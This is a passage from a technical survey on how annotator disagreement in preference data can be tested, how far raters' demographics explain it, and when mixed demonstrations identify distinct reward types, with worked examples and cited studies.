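They also bound the number of answers required. Suppose a developer wants to know whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie above or below chosen cutoffs, each true value lies at least $\Gamma$ from its cutoff, and she will accept an error probability of $\delta$ across $|\mathcal{Q}|$ pairs. It is enough to collect, for each pair,

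$$\frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6|\mathcal{Q}|}{\delta}\ \text{repeats},\qquad \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6|\mathcal{Q}|}{\delta}\ \text{single labels},\qquad \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6|\mathcal{Q}|}{\delta}\ \text{answers with the extra option}.$$

For one pair, with $\Gamma=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 3,800 repeats, 15,300 single labels and 240 answers with the extra option. These are worst-case guarantees, and an ordinary estimate needs far less data. In the example with two camps, 100 repeats would estimate the 0.64 to within about 0.15, if many single labels had already given a precise estimate of $\mu$.

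Few raters see any one pair of chatbot answers, so a developer would average both disagreement rates over many pairs. The average gap between the two rates is half the average persistent variance, as long as each pair has the same weight in both. She should count disagreements between different raters instead of squaring an estimate of $\mu$. With $n$ labels on a pair, squaring that estimate makes the estimate of $\tau$ too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n$ on average, which is 0.25 for an evenly split pair with four labels.

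The only validation so far uses simulated data. Saravanan and colleagues generated pairs that called for averaging, personalization or asking again, with matching win rates in all three groups. A rule that used 512 anonymous labels per pair did little better than chance, and only the rule that also had repeats and a "no preference" option reliably identified all three groups. Because they simulated the data from the theorems' assumptions, the experiment checks the algebra but gives no evidence about real raters.

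Independence between the two answers is the assumption most likely to fail, because people remember their earlier answers. Suppose every rater is equally likely to choose either option, but on the second occasion she copies her earlier answer 30 per cent of the time. She then contradicts herself in only 35 per cent of repeats, and the identity gives a persistent variance of 0.3 when the true value is zero.

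Real studies try to prevent this with delays and shuffling. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Every session repeated six of the comparisons and randomized the patients' sides and the order of their features each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers departed from the person's usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often on the harder comparisons. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time will give conflicting answers 32 per cent of the time when asked twice. If two such people disagreed with each other half the time, the persistent variance would be 0.36.

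Chatbot answers may be no easier to judge consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, which is close to chance. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no rate of disagreement between raters to compare with these figures, and the identity cannot be applied.

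A longer delay between sessions reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for tastes to change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Persistent variance therefore means variance that lasts for the time between the two sessions.

### When each rater judges many different pairs

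Most datasets contain no repeats, but some record who gave each answer. If each rater judged several pairs, the analyst can test whether a rater's choices on some pairs help predict her choices on others.

One approach is a logit with random slopes. Let $x$ be the difference in measured features between the first response and the second, such as length or number of headings. The probability that rater $i$ picks the first is

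$$P_i(x)=\Lambda\big(c_i+x\cdot(\theta+u_i)\big),\qquad u_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the typical weights, $u_i$ is rater $i$'s departure from them, and $c_i$ is her tendency to pick whichever response comes first. The analyst cannot observe $u_i$, so she averages the likelihood of each rater's whole record over the possible values of $u_i$ and estimates $\theta$ and $\Sigma$. If everyone shares one reward and answers equally carefully, $\Sigma$ is zero. Suppose the weight on length averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average rater then slightly favours longer answers, but about 42 per cent of raters favour shorter ones. The model does not assume distinct types, so it can detect differences of degree. Letting the slopes depend on demographic variables would show how much of the difference those variables explain.

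The estimated spread depends on the analyst's choice of features and on the assumption of a normal distribution. Testing whether the rater's identity improves prediction is a more direct check. The analyst holds out some of each rater's comparisons, fits one model that ignores the rater's identity and another that uses it, and compares the log-probability of the held-out answers under each. If raters form two equal camps that favour opposite answers 90 per cent of the time, a pooled model averages $\log 0.5=-0.69$ per answer, while a model given each rater's camp would average −0.33. The gain will be much smaller for a rater with only two or three training answers, because the model has little evidence about her camp.

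Rater identity can also improve predictions when raters share the same reward. If one rater saw only coding questions, the model can use her identity to infer something about the questions. Shuffling can remove this problem when several raters judged each pair. For each pair, the analyst randomly reassigns the answers among the people who judged it, then refits the model and recomputes the predictive gain. This preserves each pair's vote count but breaks any link between a person and her answers. If the real gain exceeds the gain in all but 1 per cent of the shuffled datasets, chance is an unlikely explanation.

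### Why one type against two needs a bootstrap

An analyst who suspects distinct types can compare a one-type model with a two-type model. The usual test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews the conditions under which this test is valid, including that the true parameters lie strictly inside their permitted range and that the data determine all of them.

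Neither condition holds when all the raters share one reward. The two-type model can represent such raters by giving the second type a share of zero, which is at the edge of the permitted range. That type's reward could then be anything. The model can also give both types the same reward, in which case the shares could be anything. To fit a second type, the procedure searches all possible rewards for the one that best matches chance patterns in the data, so the gain is larger than the standard theory predicts.

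A variance of zero is at the edge of its possible range, which has the opposite effect. With one random slope and no real differences, the estimated variance is exactly zero about half the time, so chi-squared p-values are about twice as large as they should be, and the test misses real differences. The test can fail much more badly in other models. Brazzale and Mameli note that without added constraints, the test statistic for mixtures of normal distributions with unknown variance grows without limit as the data grow, even when there is only one component.

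A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared reference with simulation:

1. Fit the one-type and two-type models to the real data and record the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate new answers from the fitted one-type model, keeping the same raters, the same pairs and the same number of answers from each rater.
3. Fit both models to the simulated answers and record the gain.
4. Repeat the simulation many times. The p-value is the share of simulated gains at least as large as the real one.

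*Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proves that this method yields the correct cutoff as the sample grows, in a normal mixture setting. No such result covers neural reward models, and retraining two of them hundreds of times is rarely feasible, so a linear reward on fixed features is a practical substitute. The analyst should also use the same number of random starting points for the real and simulated data, because the two-type fit often stops at a poor solution.

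Unlike shuffling, the bootstrap relies on realistic simulated noise. In a genetics problem that also compares one component with two, *Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait* (2018) reports that the bootstrap detected more real effects than shuffling but was more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the distribution. The paper recommends shuffling. For raters, a significant result from either method does not show how many types there are.

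### False alarms

All these tests can detect differences between raters other than differences in reward. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree in two datasets of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. They attributed the disagreement to the level of detail in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases, to unclear prompts in 20 and 22 per cent, and to errors in the responses in 14 and 24 per cent.

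Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotation errors. They may well be right, but their evidence is indirect. They inferred the causes from the texts and did not check whether a rater who chose the shorter answer once did so again in other comparisons. A rater who always favours short answers has a different reward from one who always favours long answers, but someone who favoured a short answer once may have been in a hurry. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6 out of 1.

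Unclear prompts can cause persistent variance on repeated questions without a detectable effect on random slopes or held-out prediction. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and one response described the server while the other imitated its command line. A rater who reads the prompt as a request for imitation will probably read it that way again next week, but her reading need not predict her choices on other pairs. A developer who sees this pattern should rewrite the prompts. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, warns that raters' backgrounds can affect how they interpret prompts. When that happens, some groups will misread many prompts in the same direction, and the pattern will be less clear.

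Position effects can produce even larger errors. If every rater always picks the response shown first, and the interface fixes the order for each rater so that half see A first and half see B first, then two raters disagree half the time, no rater contradicts herself, and the identity gives the maximum persistent variance of 1. If the interface instead randomizes the order each time, the estimate falls to zero. If it reverses the order on the second occasion, every rater contradicts herself and the estimate is −1. A variance can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign of position effects. Pairs of identical responses also help detect them, since a rater without position bias should choose the first about half the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a similarity-rating study that used identical pairs as attention checks, and raters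 gave 46 of the 48 pairs the top score.

Raters' preferences weaken as they tire. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others changed their answers more or less at random. Raters who work longer shifts may therefore seem to care less about everything. To correct for this, the analyst can model the position of each comparison within the session, or compare raters only at similar points in their shifts.

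Differences in attention are harder to remove. Xing writes the log odds of a choice as $\eta+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is her attention to it, and $\eta$ is a default preference, such as one for fluent prose. Near-even choices may mean that the responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few raters noticed.

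Xing illustrates uneven attention with a task that has a correct answer, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Everyone had the same goal, but the slope relating their choices to the true difference ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a one-step difference, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61 per cent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 per cent. A random-slope test would show strong differences between these people.

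The remedy is a stricter null hypothesis. Instead of comparing the data with one reward and identical raters, the analyst can let each rater have her own level of care $s_i\ge0$ and her own side habit $c_i$:

$$P_i(a\succ b)=\Lambda\big(c_i+s_i\,(r(a)-r(b))\big).$$

A low $s_i$ weakens a preference but cannot reverse it. The data can therefore reject this model only if some raters reliably prefer what others reliably reject, or at least if raters disagree about how much one feature matters relative to another. The analyst can fit a version of the model with a second reward and find the test's cutoff with the same bootstrap.

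Even reversed preferences do not prove that raters hold different rewards. Suppose one answer is fluent but contains a factual error. Raters who catch the error choose the plainer answer, and those who miss it choose the fluent one. The two groups seem to hold opposite rewards, though they would agree if they all knew about the error. Xing proves more generally that, with suitable defaults, any reward can account for any set of choice probabilities.

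A developer can separate the two explanations by giving a sample of raters more time, or pointing out the error, and asking them again. If the camps merge, the original disagreement came from attention. Response times take less effort to collect and can give a hint. In the bar task, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, information that their choices alone did not contain. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) list completion time among the quality checks that do not penalize disagreement, along with control questions so clear that nobody could reasonably differ. Developers need such checks because the usual one, discarding raters who disagree with the majority, would remove the people whose rewards differ.

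| Test | Data needed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of win rates across pairs | Anonymous labels on many overlapping pairs | No single Bradley–Terry reward fits; mixed prompts or uneven attention could be the cause |
| Repeated questions | Two answers from some raters, and answers from others, on the same pairs | Raters differ in a lasting way on those pairs, through taste, interpretation, habit or care |
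| Random slopes | Rater identifiers, several answers each, measured features | Raters weigh the features differently or answer with different care |
| Held-out prediction | Rater identifiers, several answers each, some set aside | Knowing the rater helps to predict new choices; she may have seen different kinds of question |
| Shuffled rater labels | Rater identifiers and several raters per pair | The link between raters and answers is stronger than chance |
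| Bootstrap of one type against two | Rater identifiers and several answers each | One reward with the assumed noise does not fit; the number of types remains open |
| Bootstrap with individual care and side habits | The same, with randomized order | Raters differ in what they favour, beyond differences in care; some may have missed a flaw |
| Asking again with more time or information | New answers from the same raters | Disagreement that remains is unlikely to come from oversight |

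## How much raters' demographics explain

Learning a rater's tastes from her answers takes many comparisons, while asking her age takes seconds. If age, gender, race, education and country predicted raters' unobserved types well, a developer could sort raters by type before they judged anything.

Whether raters' demographics can explain their disagreement depends on three claims that people often confuse: that groups differ on average, that knowing a rater's group improves predictions of her answers, and, most strongly, that differences between groups account for most of the disagreement. Most of the published evidence concerns averages, but groups can differ on average even when knowing a rater's group barely helps predict her answers.

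### Measuring the share

Suppose raters score texts on a scale. The analyst first fits a model with an effect for each text and each rater:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+t_j+u_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that rater $i$ gives text $j$, $t_j$ is how high that text tends to score, $u_i$ is how far the rater's scores tend to lie above or below other people's on the same texts, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. Say the variance of $u_i$ comes out at 0.50. The analyst then adds the rater's demographic traits $d_i$, with weights $\gamma$:

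$$y_{ij}=\mu+t_j+\gamma\cdot d_i+u_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Now $u_i$ covers only the differences between raters that the traits don't explain. If its variance falls from 0.50 to 0.45, demographics explain $(0.50-0.45)/0.50$, or 10 per cent, of the variance between raters.

For comparisons between two responses, the analyst does the same with the variance of the random slopes from the previous section.

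A highly significant coefficient can still explain very little of the variance. Suppose two groups of 1,000 raters differ by 0.14 in average score, and the variance across all the raters is 0.50. The gap accounts for $0.14^2/4\approx0.005$ of that variance, or 1 per cent. If each rater scores enough texts to make her average precise, the standard error of the gap is about 0.031. The gap is then 4.5 standard errors from zero, and one that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 samples. But a rater drawn at random from the higher-scoring group will outscore one drawn at random from the other group only 56 per cent of the time.

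### Where groups differ on average

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. For one part of it, 262 raters gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. Pei and Jurgens then regressed the ratings on the raters' traits, with an effect for each comment. Their main estimates were these:

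| Raters | Compared with | Difference in rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.184 | 0.045 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.405 | 0.078 |
| White | Asian | −0.104 | 0.038 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.309 | 0.050 |
| Women | Men | −0.022 | 0.020 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.235 | 0.060 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.052 | 0.029 |

Ratings differ by race and age in these estimates, but the gap between men and women is close to zero. Even the largest difference is less than half a point. The standard errors are probably too small, because the regression has no rater effect and so treats one person's 50 ratings as if 50 people had given them. If a tenth of the variance on any one comment came from some raters being consistently harsher than others, the true standard errors would be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+49\times0.1}\approx2.4$. The estimate for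 Black raters would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, though the estimates for Latino raters and people in their early sixties would still be more than two standard errors from zero. Pei and Jurgens also chose mostly borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most.

Differences between groups may reflect skill rather than taste. On another POPQUORN task, a reading test with right and wrong answers, people with graduate degrees scored higher than those who had finished only high school. A similar gap could arise in a preference task if some raters notice errors that others miss.

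*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed sexism labels on 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, with six labels per tweet. Gender and age were highly significant in a regression without tweet or rater effects, but neither remained significant when the researchers added those effects. Some differences by ethnicity and region did remain, and raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of raters in Europe of calling a tweet sexist. Fewer than a quarter of the people who labelled English tweets lived in English-speaking countries, so familiarity with the language may have contributed to these differences.

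Demographic effects on judgements of chatbot safety are harder to measure because few datasets have enough raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They removed 19 for careless work, and each of the remaining 104 judged every conversation, so differences between raters are not confounded with differences in what they read. The dataset has 36,400 sets of ratings, but the precision of group comparisons depends on the number of people, and each of the four largest racial groups has only 21 to 25. With 22 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.3 standard deviations. A trait that explained 8 per cent of the variance between those raters would therefore go undetected about half the time.

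Aroyo and colleagues also measured how much raters within each racial group agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most by one measure and White raters by two others, so which group looks most uniform depends on the measure.

### How much of the disagreement they explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) estimated how much raters' traits explain the variation in ratings in ten datasets, using a regression with an effect for each text. Their percentages are shares of all variation, including the variation between texts, which raters' traits cannot explain. In the offensiveness data, for example, differences between comments account for 29 per cent of the variation. The traits account for 2.9 per cent, which is 4.1 per cent of the remaining 71. The last column of the table gives the traits' share of the remaining variation for seven of the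 datasets.

| Judgement | Traits recorded | Share of all variation | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Irony, raters in five countries | Demographics | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |
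| Social acceptability, mostly US raters | Demographics | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Recorded traits do not account for most of the disagreement in any of these tasks. But the last column understates their share of the lasting differences between raters, because disagreement also includes one-off errors. If lasting differences made up only a third of the disagreement about offensiveness, the traits would explain about 12 per cent of those differences. For comparison, Hu and Collier found that traits explained 72 per cent of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, though these traits included political attitudes as well as demographics.

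Mohammadi and colleagues report that demographics account for 8 per cent of the variance in the sexism labels, but this figure is all residual variance. Tweets, raters and languages made up 92.3 per cent of the variance in their model, and they attributed the rest to demographics and residual error. A logistic model fixes the residual variance at 3.29, which is 7.7 per cent of their total of 42.85, so the remainder would be the same size if demographics explained nothing. A developer needs to know how much the variance between raters, 5.54 in their model, would have risen without the demographic variables.

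Strong disagreement does not imply a strong demographic pattern either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares five datasets: the DICES safety ratings, the two POPQUORN rating tasks, a large toxicity dataset and a set of ratings of how doctors talk to patients. The safety ratings had the lowest agreement, with an alpha of 0.24, and also the weakest link to demographics. Their largest demographic coefficient was 0.56, compared with 1.35 to 2.53 for the other datasets. The safety scale has three points and the others have five, but the safety coefficient would still be the smallest if it were doubled to allow for this.

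### Predicting one person's answers

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for its members. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individual raters' labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, about 22 each. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained models with raters shuffled between groups.

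For male raters, the baseline scored 68.0 on an accuracy measure that weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally. It scored 67.7 with the true groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones. None of the differences was statistically significant for any group. The experiment shows that demographics add little once a model has about 20 answers from a person. It leaves open whether demographics help when the model has no answers from that person.

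A later experiment, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), included raters who were absent from the training data. It combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 raters in the United States. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an identifier for the rater.

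When familiar raters judged new texts, demographics improved predictions a little and the rater's identifier improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier gave no substantial gain. For unfamiliar raters, demographics were barely better than the text alone. The researchers suspected that the model had been using traits to identify individual raters, so they compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who shared a common one. Demographics helped mainly with the unique raters and gave no consistent gains for the others. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can memorize her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

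By contrast, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of hate speech ratings over the text alone, while rater identifiers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets or model designs may explain the conflict. Demographics may also matter more when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic posts. In a later paper, Fleisig and colleagues report that race was important in the 2023 study but gender and education were not. Knowing raters' social media use and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem greatly improved predictions. A few questions about the task may therefore indicate a rater's type better than demographics do.

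Xu and colleagues make a more favourable case for demographics. Their model uses the text and the rater's identity and traits to choose which specialized subnetworks process each rating. On the toxicity data, it outperformed every model they compared it with in every demographic group. But the model also learns a separate representation of each rater, so this result does not show how much the demographics contributed.

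Demographics can also predict how much a panel will disagree without predicting how any member will answer. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, found that knowing the raters' traits improved predictions of how much they would disagree about a text. They then varied the traits artificially, for example through all 28 combinations of four genders and seven ethnicities, to see whether the predicted disagreement changed. A large change suggests that the disagreement depends on who is asked, while a small change suggests that the text is controversial among people of all kinds. This could help a developer decide which texts need more raters, but it would not sort the raters into types.

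### Preferences between chatbot answers

Most of this evidence concerns ratings of single texts, many of them offensive. Preferences between chatbot answers may follow a different pattern. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two anonymous models at once, on a subject of their choice, and say which did better. The researchers estimated an overall strength for each of the 28 models, with adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics.

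Model rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. However, rank changes can exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. People of different ages may also have discussed different subjects, in which case the age gap partly reflects how well each model handles those subjects.

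The study finds differences between groups but cannot show how much of the variance between individuals they explain. Its 119,890 judgements are answers to five questions about each pair of models, and each participant judged only about one pair on average, so there is no way to separate lasting individual tastes from chance.

Datasets with repeated judgements could be used to estimate how much of the variance between raters demographics explain. Researchers already use two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, to test personalized reward models. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the PRISM team's finding that cultural background, age, gender and personal values lead to substantial variation in how people rate responses. That finding, too, concerns whether groups differ. To estimate the share of variance explained, a developer would still need to fit the model with and without demographics.

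### Reasons to record demographics anyway

A demographic trait that explains little of the variation between individuals can still bias the average if the sample over-represents one group. Suppose 60 per cent of younger raters and 40 per cent of older raters prefer short answers, and the population is half young and half old. Age then explains only 4 per cent of the variance in this preference. But if nine in ten raters are young, 58 per cent of the sample will prefer short answers, compared with 50 per cent of the population. A developer who has recorded raters' ages can correct this by reweighting, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data.

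Such imbalances are common. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, cite evidence that over 60 per cent of crowdworkers in the United States are women, while in most of the world they are disproportionately men. Unless a dataset records who its raters were, later users cannot tell which population it represents. Developers also need these records for fairness audits. For example, they cannot check whether a reward model predicts older people's choices less accurately without knowing which raters are older. Fleisig and colleagues add that it is important to hear from people of different backgrounds even if they often agree.

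Demographics are also the only information available about a rater with no history, but even one rating can be more informative. In the example at the start of this section, demographics reduced the variance in a new rater's harshness by 10 per cent. Suppose the noise in a single rating has a variance of 1.0, twice the variance between raters. If the developer already knows how high the text tends to score, one rating from the new person reduces the variance in that person's harshness by $0.5/(0.5+1.0)$, or 33 per cent. Demographics would be more informative than one rating only if the noise variance were over nine times the variance between raters. A comparison between two responses usually carries less information than a rating, so it might take a few comparisons to learn more than demographics provide.

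### Stereotypes, coarse categories and privacy

A system that treats people according to their group's average will be wrong about many of them, and language models seem to exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares real survey respondents with ones simulated by language models. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in simulated people's. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent. A developer who filled gaps in her data with simulated members of each group could therefore create the clear demographic types she was looking for. Mohammadi and colleagues found that giving a model a demographic persona did not reliably improve its sexism labels, and one model's accuracy on Spanish tweets fell from 64 to 58 per cent.

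Standard demographic categories can miss experience that affects how people label. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which local people with community ties gave very different labels from trained graduate students in social work. Standard demographic questions would not have identified that local knowledge. Researchers also merge or drop categories to get usable samples. Mohammadi and colleagues grouped 45 countries into five regions and removed 69 of 725 raters, including all three who identified as Middle Eastern, because their groups were too small.

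Finer categories would make raters easier to identify. Xu and colleagues count 177 different combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education among the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN, so at least 92 of those people have a combination that nobody else in the dataset shares. Anyone who knew these facts about one of them could find all of that person's ratings. An arbitrary identifier for each rater would reveal less and, in experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, predicted raters' answers better than demographics did. A developer could use such identifiers to model types and store the demographics separately for reweighting and audits. Fleisig and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking minority groups for their views can burden them, especially if the resulting system serves them no better.

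## What demonstrations by many experts can reveal about their rewards

Demographics are weak predictors of a person's type, so most of the evidence has to come from her behaviour. Before choosing an algorithm, an analyst should ask what she could learn from unlimited data on behaviour. Econometricians call a quantity identified if only one value of it is consistent with the distribution of the data.

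People's rewards affect the data only through what they do. The analyst can therefore first estimate each type's policy and share of the experts from the mixed records, then find a reward that explains each policy. If each person makes enough choices, the data can usually determine the policies. But even unlimited data on one person cannot determine their reward unless the analyst observes them acting on the same reward in different circumstances or assumes something about its form.

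### From mixed records to separate policies

Suppose half the riders at a junction turn left with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.3. As with the two towns of cyclists, observing each rider for one morning reveals only the average, 0.55. A second morning reveals that riders differ, because they turn left both times with probability $0.5\times0.8^2+0.5\times0.3^2=0.365$, while riders of a single type would do so with probability $0.55^2=0.3025$. But two mornings are not enough to tell how they differ, because both probabilities would be the same if 80 per cent of riders turned left with probability 0.675 and 20 per cent with probability 0.05.

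Observing a third morning gives the probability of three left turns, 0.2695. The unknowns are the types' probabilities $p$ and $q$ and the share $w$ of the first type, and there are now three equations:

$$wp+(1-w)q=0.55,\qquad wp^2+(1-w)q^2=0.365,\qquad wp^3+(1-w)q^3=0.2695.$$

To solve these equations, let $p$ and $q$ be the two solutions of a quadratic $x^2=sx-t$. Averaging this over the types gives $0.365=0.55s-t$, and multiplying it by $x$ before averaging gives $0.2695=0.365s-0.55t$. Hence $s=1.1$ and $t=0.24$, the solutions are 0.8 and 0.3, and the share is one half. Only the order of the types remains ambiguous. In the rival population, the probability of three left turns is 0.246 instead of 0.2695. The analyst would need about 1,400 riders before this gap reached two standard errors, so identified types can still be hard to estimate.

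Three choices work because they are three views of the same hidden type, independent of one another once the type is fixed. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build a general condition on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. For each view $j$, write a matrix with one row per type, containing that type's probability of each outcome. Let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. With $r$ types, three views identify the shares and all the rows, up to the names of the types, if

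$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ \ge\ 2r+2.$$

If two types behave differently in every view, then every $I_j$ is 2, which just meets the condition. Two views are not enough, because their joint table is a product of two matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product.

A choice between two options cannot have $I_j$ above 2, so more types require more choices. The analyst can combine several choices into one view. For example, two turns at different junctions have four joint outcomes, which can be enough for four types. Allman and colleagues use this approach to show that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ two-way choices suffice for $r$ types, or five choices for four types. The result is generic, meaning it can fail only for a negligible set of cases, such as two types with identical behaviour. It also assumes that the number of types is known.

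These counts assume that the analyst sees each rider choose in different situations. If she always watches the same junction, she learns only how often each rider turned left. Four types have four probabilities of turning left and three free shares, seven unknowns in all, so she would need at least seven mornings per rider instead of five. Kops and colleagues assume that the analyst knows what some types never choose. They add to Kruskal's theorem the condition that each type can be matched to a different option that it sometimes picks.

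In a sequence of decisions, even one person's choices are not independent, because each choice affects the next state. But if the types share the same transition probabilities, as riders on the same roads do, the probability of a path of three decisions is

$$p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\,p(s_3\mid s_2,a_2)\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k(s_1)\,\pi_k(a_1\mid s_1)\,\pi_k(a_2\mid s_2)\,\pi_k(a_3\mid s_3),$$

where $\mu_k$ is type $k$'s distribution of starting states. The analyst can estimate the transition probabilities and divide them out, which leaves three independent views. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove that three periods suffice in a simple case of this kind. The observed circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and must shift the types' choices in sufficiently different ways. If past choices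 also affect present ones directly, six periods are enough, provided that the process is stationary and depends only on the previous period.

### How long the records must be

Three choices per person can be enough to identify the types but too few to classify each person reliably. In the example, even an analyst who knew both policies would misclassify 16 per cent of riders after three mornings, but fewer than 1 per cent after twenty. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) reports that methods based on records of length three have needed about 100 million records to bring classification error below 10 per cent. It also proves a bound under which accuracy improves exponentially with record length.

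*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) studies types that differ in how the environment responds to them. Each unlabeled trajectory comes from one of $K$ Markov decision processes with different transition probabilities. Estimating all of a type's transition probabilities from one trajectory would require a very long trajectory, so the method pools all the trajectories to find the few directions in which the types' transition probabilities can vary, then compares individual trajectories only along those directions.

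Their guarantee requires every pair of types to differ by at least $\Delta$ in their next-state probabilities after some action in some state, and both types to encounter that combination at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\Delta$ and $\alpha$, about $K^2S$ trajectories, each of length about $K^{3/2}t_{\text{mix}}$, are enough to label every trajectory correctly. Here $S$ is the number of states, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before someone's position stops depending on where she started. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies this number of trajectories by 256 and their length by 64, though Kausik and colleagues call this part of their bound conservative.

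They tested the method on 1,000 trajectories from two types of process on an 8×8 grid with a mixing time of about 25 steps. Errors fell sharply once the trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps. The method labelled 96.6 per cent of the trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2 per cent for expectation-maximization started from random guesses.

In that experiment both types followed the same policy in different worlds. In reward learning, the riders usually use the same roads and differ in what they choose, so $\Delta$ is zero and the guarantee does not apply directly. But an analyst can treat each combination of state and action as a single state. For a given type, these combinations form a Markov chain in which the probability of moving from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ is $p(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_k(a'\mid s')$, so different policies produce different chains. The guarantee for mixtures of chains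 then applies, though it requires a number of trajectories that grows with the number of state–action combinations.

### Why a policy does not determine a reward

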